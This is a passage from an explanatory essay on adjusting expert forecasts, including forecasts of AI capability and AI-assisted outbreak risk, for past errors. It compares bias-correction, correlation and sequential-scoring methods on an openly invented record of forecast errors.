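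After seeing the results, 65 of the forecasters again estimated the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, defined as one causing 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage (a broader definition than in the first study). Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. To decide how much an error of known size should change the risk, they had to judge how closely success at three laboratory tasks tracks the danger of an outbreak. When asked to suppose that a future trial found 25% of novices succeeding with AI and 5% without, they gave a median estimate of 0.7%.

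They expected 7% to succeed with AI if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. An analyst could raise those figures because forecasts of benchmark scores have been too low, or lower them because the one scored forecast of this kind was too high. The trial is the closer match, but it is a single result from models that are now more than a year old.

### When short-run errors are the only evidence

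Supporters of correcting risk estimates can reply that nobody will ever have a track record on catastrophes, so short-run errors are the only evidence. Ignoring those errors also assumes something, that an expert's biases on different subjects are unrelated. An expert who keeps being surprised by what AI can do may well have underestimated what people will do with it.

If capabilities keep arriving early, the analyst should raise P, which raises the overall risk whenever r₁ is greater than r₀. Early arrivals are a much weaker reason to change r₁, the probability of catastrophe given a capability. The hierarchical model carries a bias from one subject to another only in proportion to the correlation between them, and the analyst needs errors in both subjects to estimate that correlation. There are no observed errors for r₁, so any correlation the analyst uses comes entirely from the prior.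 The 2022 tournament gives no reason to choose a large one, because accuracy on short-run questions was almost unrelated to estimates of long-run risk. That result also doesn't show which risk estimates were right.

Better evidence may come from settings where researchers can observe many outcomes. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again to see the effect. This method could measure how much worse forecasters are at causal questions than at ordinary ones, though skill at predicting a game may not carry over to epidemics.

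Meanwhile, the analyst can leave the conditional risk unchanged and widen the uncertainty around it. Suppose the log odds of r₁ have a normal distribution centred on the log odds of 1.5%, with a standard deviation of 1. The 95% range then runs from 0.2% to 9.8%. Using this range keeps the analyst from treating 1.5% as a measurement. It can also change decisions, because a cheap safeguard may be worth having anywhere in the range, but an expensive one only near the top.

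Widening the range raises the average probability to about 2.4%, because the range stretches much further above 1.5% than below it. This doesn't show whether 1.5% is too high or too low, but someone calculating expected deaths should use the average, so their estimate rises by more than half without any new evidence of danger. The increase depends on the choice of log odds and a standard deviation of 1, and past forecast errors support neither choice.

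## What the methods give on the same short record

Running every method on one record shows how much the choice between them matters. The record here is invented. An expert has nine log timing errors, from oldest to newest:

−0.3, −0.1, −0.4, 0.0, −0.2, −0.2, then +0.4, +0.6, +0.5.

The first six errors average −0.2, so events took about 22% longer than the expert forecast. After the field changed, the last three errors average +0.5, so events took 61% of the forecast wait. The noise in each error has a variance of 0.09 (a standard deviation of 0.3). The expert now says another milestone is ten years away. The corrected wait is 10 years divided by e to the power of the estimated bias.

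| Method | Calculation | Weight on the six old errors | Estimated bias | Ten years becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | 0 | 10 years |
| Plain mean | 0.3/9 | 67% | +0.03 | 9.7 years |
| Forgetting factor of 0.8 | 0.876/4.329 | 44% | +0.20 | 8.2 years |
| Half of the last error | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0% | +0.25 | 7.8 years |
| Kalman filter | Nine updates | 14% | +0.42 | 6.6 years |
| Best mix across a known break | 0.056 × (−0.2) + 0.944 × 0.5 | 6% | +0.46 | 6.3 years |
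| New errors only | 1.5/3 | 0% | +0.50 | 6.1 years |

For the forgetting factor, the weighted errors add up to 0.876 and the weights to 4.329.

The Kalman filter starts from a bias estimate of zero with a variance of 0.25 and uses a step variance of 0.04. Its first gain is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74, which takes the estimate to −0.22. By the sixth error the gain has settled at 0.48 and the estimate is −0.18. The seventh error is 0.58 above that estimate, so the estimate rises by 0.28, to +0.10. The eighth error raises it to +0.34 and the ninth to +0.42.

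The record has the same noise, numbers of errors and shift (0.7) as the earlier example of a known break, so the best mix again gives the old average a weight of 0.03/(0.49 + 0.015 + 0.03), or 0.056. Allowing for noise in the observed shift lowers the estimated bias only from 0.461 to 0.457.

Only the Kalman filter includes a prior belief that the bias is near zero. If the analyst also shrinks the average of the new errors toward zero, using the same prior variance of 0.25, averaging gives 6.4 years instead of 6.1.

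The methods disagree mostly because they weight the six old errors differently. The plain mean gives them two thirds of the weight and leaves the forecast almost unchanged. Most of the methods that give them little or no weight cut the forecast by a third or more. The exception is taking half of the last error, which also ignores the old errors but makes a smaller cut because it puts the other half of the weight on zero.

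The Kalman filter's result also depends on the noise variance, which an analyst would normally have to estimate. Within each period, the invented errors have a variance of about 0.017, much less than 0.09. With that lower variance, the filter would give more weight to the recent errors and give 6.0 years instead of 6.6.

The outcome is much less certain than these differences suggest. Even if the analyst is right to use only the new errors, the estimated bias has a variance of 0.03, and the next error adds noise with a variance of 0.09. The 95% range for the wait is then 3.1 to 12 years, which includes all seven answers in the table.

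### One more error, or one shared surprise

Two small changes to the record show how fragile the answers are. The first adds a tenth error of −0.2, the same as the old average. In the second, the analyst learns that the last three errors had the same cause, such as a new AI system that raised scores on three benchmarks, and counts them as one error of +0.5.

| Method | Original record | With a tenth error of −0.2 | Last three counted as one |
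|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Plain mean | 9.7 years | 9.9 years | 11.1 years |
| Forgetting factor of 0.8 | 8.2 years | 8.9 years | 10.2 years |
| Half of the last error | 7.8 years | 11.1 years | 7.8 years |
| Kalman filter | 6.6 years | 8.9 years | 8.7 years |
| Best mix across a known break | 6.3 years | 7.5 years | 6.7 years |
| New errors only | 6.1 years | 7.2 years | 6.1 years |

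With the tenth error included, the half-error method lengthens the forecast instead of shortening it, a change of more than three years. The Kalman filter's result rises from 6.6 years to 8.9. The results of the methods that assume a break change by little more than a year, because these methods average the new error with three others and still assume the break happened.

Counting the last three errors as one makes the plain mean and the forgetting factor lengthen the forecast. The estimate from the new errors alone stays at 6.1 years, but this is misleading because it now depends on a single noisy observation. Its 95% range widens to 2.6 to 13.9 years.

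The evidence that the bias changed at all also gets weaker. The gap of 0.7 between the two averages is 3.3 standard errors with three independent new errors, but 2.2 with only one.

### How many errors the record really contains

The three recent errors might be partly independent, in which case they are worth more than one observation but fewer than three. If m errors all have the same variance, and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their effective number is

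m / (1 + ρ(m − 1)).

The formula goes back to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) derives it for reports that share a source, where ρ is the share of each report's noise variance that comes from the source. The three errors count as three when ρ = 0, as 1.5 when ρ = 0.5, and as one when ρ = 1. The analyst puts this effective number, instead of the actual number of new errors, into the formula for the best mix. With ρ = 0.5, the forecast becomes 6.5 years.

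Each additional error of the same kind helps less, because the effective number of errors can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of only 0.1, the limit is about ten, whether someone runs 100 trials or 1,000 (*Phantom Evidence*, 2026). Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that the upper limits on the precision of dependent sources tend to be remarkably low.

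For AI benchmarks the correlation may be high. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined 96 configurations of recent AI models with scores on all twelve benchmarks studied. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. If forecast errors were equally correlated, three would be worth 1.16 independent errors, and no number of them could be worth more than 1.27.

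That figure is only a rough guide, because Zhu measured scores rather than forecast errors. Newer models do better on nearly everything, and forecasters could have expected that general improvement. Zhu therefore also removed the part of each score that the model's release date could predict. The main common factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variation fell from 75% to 60%, though the size of the drop is very uncertain. So benchmarks may still move together after allowing for the general trend, and errors about them probably do too. In the 2022 tournament, participants underestimated AI on all four outcomes the Forecasting Research Institute reported.

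The correlation is probably lower between benchmarks that test different skills. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a single capability score, which predicts most of its benchmark results well. But the paper cites an analysis that found a second pattern, common in Anthropic's Claude models, of strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics. An unexpectedly good coding model might therefore cause forecast errors on several coding benchmarks but not on vision ones.

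Bara tested the effect of ignoring shared sources by having language-model agents read memos about 300 fictional companies and estimate each company's revenue. With one report per company, a nominal 95% range contained the true figure 94% of the time. With 32 reports that all drew on the same memo, it did so only 26% of the time when the calculation treated the reports as independent. When the calculation allowed for the common source, the range contained the true figure between 85% and 94% of the time. The agents tended to make the same mistakes in reading a memo, which helps explain why this was still below 95%.

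An analyst can't reliably find the right correlation from how similar the errors are. Bara shows why with two reports that agree and are each right 70% of the time. The reports look the same whether they are independent or one is a copy of the other, but the probability that they are right is 84.5% in the first case and 70% in the second. For AI forecasts, the analyst has to look at what caused each outcome, for instance whether the same model set the record on all three benchmarks.

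### Choosing a method without hindsight

It is fairer to test the methods on the nine errors in order than to notice the jump first and pick the method that handles jumps best. At each point, every method forecasts the next error using only the earlier ones, and the analyst scores the forecast. Statisticians call this a prequential score, and *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) traces the approach to work by Dawid in 1984. The totals are comparable only if all the methods forecast the same errors.

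Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, warn against the common alternative of leaving out one observation at a time and predicting it from all the others. That lets later observations help to predict earlier ones. In the invented record, if the analyst leaves out each of the last three errors in turn and predicts it from the other two, the squared errors total 0.045. If the analyst instead predicts each from only the earlier ones, starting from zero because there were no new errors yet, the total is 0.20.

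Bürkner and his co-authors also set a minimum number of observations before scoring begins. Scoring here starts after one error because the record is so short. The table gives the total squared forecast error for each of the five methods that don't need a break date.

| Method | Second to sixth errors | Seventh to ninth errors | Total | Weight in an average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.250 | 0.770 | 1.020 | 14% |
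| Plain mean | 0.151 | 1.146 | 1.297 | 6% |
| Forgetting factor of 0.8 | 0.161 | 0.910 | 1.071 | 12% |
| Half of the last error | 0.215 | 0.450 | 0.665 | 40% |
| Kalman filter | 0.155 | 0.621 | 0.777 | 28% |

After six errors, the plain mean had the best score, but over the next three it was the worst of the five methods, worse even than making no correction. After nine errors, correcting by half of the last error has the best score. An analyst who chooses it for that reason may do no better, and it would have badly missed the tenth error of −0.2 in the earlier example.

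Starting afresh after the sixth error would have given a total of 0.351, better than all five methods. But that comparison is fair only if the analyst had chosen the restart date based on outside events, before seeing the seventh error.

Averaging the methods avoids having to bet on one of them. Bernaciak and Griffin (2022), in *A loss discounting framework for model averaging and selection*, weight each method by its past scores, giving recent scores more influence:

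weight of method k = exp(L(k)) / Σ exp(L(j)),

where L(k) is the sum of method k's past scores, each multiplied by a discount factor once for every step of its age. With the log score, no discounting, and normal forecasts that all have the same variance σ², the weight is proportional to

exp(−total squared error / 2σ²).

The weights in the table use a σ² of 0.17, close to the Kalman filter's variance for the next error. The average estimated bias is +0.24, which corrects the ten-year forecast to 7.8 years. With a σ² of 0.09, which leaves out uncertainty about the bias, the half-error method's weight rises from 40% to 55% and the forecast becomes 7.6 years. A discount factor of 0.8 on the scores, with σ² back at 0.17, gives 7.9 years. The averaged forecast therefore varies much less across these settings than the individual methods' forecasts differ from one another.

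Averaging would also have been safer after six errors. The five weights were then between 16% and 22%, so the plain mean's slight lead would have had very little effect on the average.

Discounting the scores matters more in a long record with repeated breaks. Bernaciak and Griffin simulated about 2,000 periods in which the true level kept jumping between −1, 0 and 1, while each of 20 forecasters assumed a level that never changed. Bayesian averaging without discounting soon put nearly all its weight on the wrong forecaster and had an average log score of −4.34 (higher is better). Discounting with a factor chosen on the first 250 periods raised the score to −0.50, and averaging over several discount factors raised it to −0.42. McAlinn and West's method scored −0.73 because it was slow to adjust after each jump.

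### How little nine outcomes can decide

The sequential scores can't show which method is better. Correcting by half of the last error beat the Kalman filter by an average of 0.014 per forecast, but that difference has a standard error of 0.020. If the scores kept varying in the same way, the difference would reach two standard errors after about 66 forecasts. Even the gap between the best and worst of the five methods, 0.079 per forecast, is only 1.5 standard errors.

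Those standard errors may be too small. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues, 2020) shows that estimates of the uncertainty are unreliable when there are few observations, when two models make similar predictions, or when there are outliers that neither model allows for. The paper studies leave-one-out cross-validation, but a standard error based on eight sequential forecasts is unlikely to be more reliable.

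Counting the last three errors as one, because they share a surprise, changes the ranking of the methods as well as their corrections. Each method then has six forecasts to score instead of eight. Making no correction has the lowest total of the five methods, at 0.50, compared with 0.58 for correcting by half of the last error and 0.62 for the Kalman filter. The faster methods' apparent success therefore depended on counting the same surprise three times. The averaged forecast moves from 7.8 years to 9.4.

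It is also hard to separate skill from luck in forecasting tournaments. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay 2025) compares the Brier scores of a forecaster who knows that the true probability of each event is 50% and one who says 60%. The worse forecaster has about a 16% chance of winning over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400. Over nine questions the chance is one half, because the worse forecaster wins whenever five or more of the events happen. MacKay won his own department's tournament on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup by 0.002, but he thinks a margin of about 0.02 would be needed to show skill and concludes that he probably got lucky.

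*Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) simulated a contest among 57 people. Even if the actual winner's probabilities had been exactly right, that person would have needed about 576 matches to have a 95% chance of finishing first.

Analysts who expect more outcomes can test again after each one. In *Sequential Scoring Rule Evaluation for Forecast Method Selection*, Frazier and Poskitt (2025) note that the usual tests for comparing forecasts are accurate only in large samples. Their alternative updates a running measure of the evidence after each outcome and stops when it crosses a boundary set in advance, which controls the risk of a wrong decision even in small samples. A common boundary for tests of this type is 20 to 1. In the invented record, the ratio of the weight on half of the last error to the weight on the plain mean is only 6.4 to 1, so the analyst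 would keep both methods and wait for more outcomes.

### A procedure for the analyst

The analyst has too few outcomes to prove that one method is right, but can limit the damage from a wrong choice and show how much the answer depends on the method.

1. List every signed error with the date of the forecast and the date of the outcome. Include overdue milestones as upper limits.
2. Group errors that had the same cause, and choose a correlation for each group before comparing any methods. Try a higher and a lower value as well.
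3. Decide from outside events whether there was a break and when. Check also whether the expert has already corrected for past errors.
4. Run several methods, always including no correction. Liu and Vasnev prove that an ideal correction, based on the true expected error, can't increase the average squared error, but they warn that an estimated correction can.
5. Score each method's forecast of the next error in sequence, starting all of them at the same point. Average the methods by their scores unless one is clearly better.
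6. Repeat the calculation without the newest error, and again with each group of related errors counted as one.
7. Publish the original forecast next to the corrected one, with a range for the outcome and the settings used. Keep both forecasts so that someone can score them later.

For the invented record, the analyst could report that the expert said ten years and that the averaged correction gives 7.8 years, with a 95% range of about 3 to 18. The individual methods gave 6.1 to 10 years. If the three recent errors all came from one surprise, the averaged correction gives 9.4 years, so the analyst should also say whether one surprise or three separate errors seems more likely, and why.
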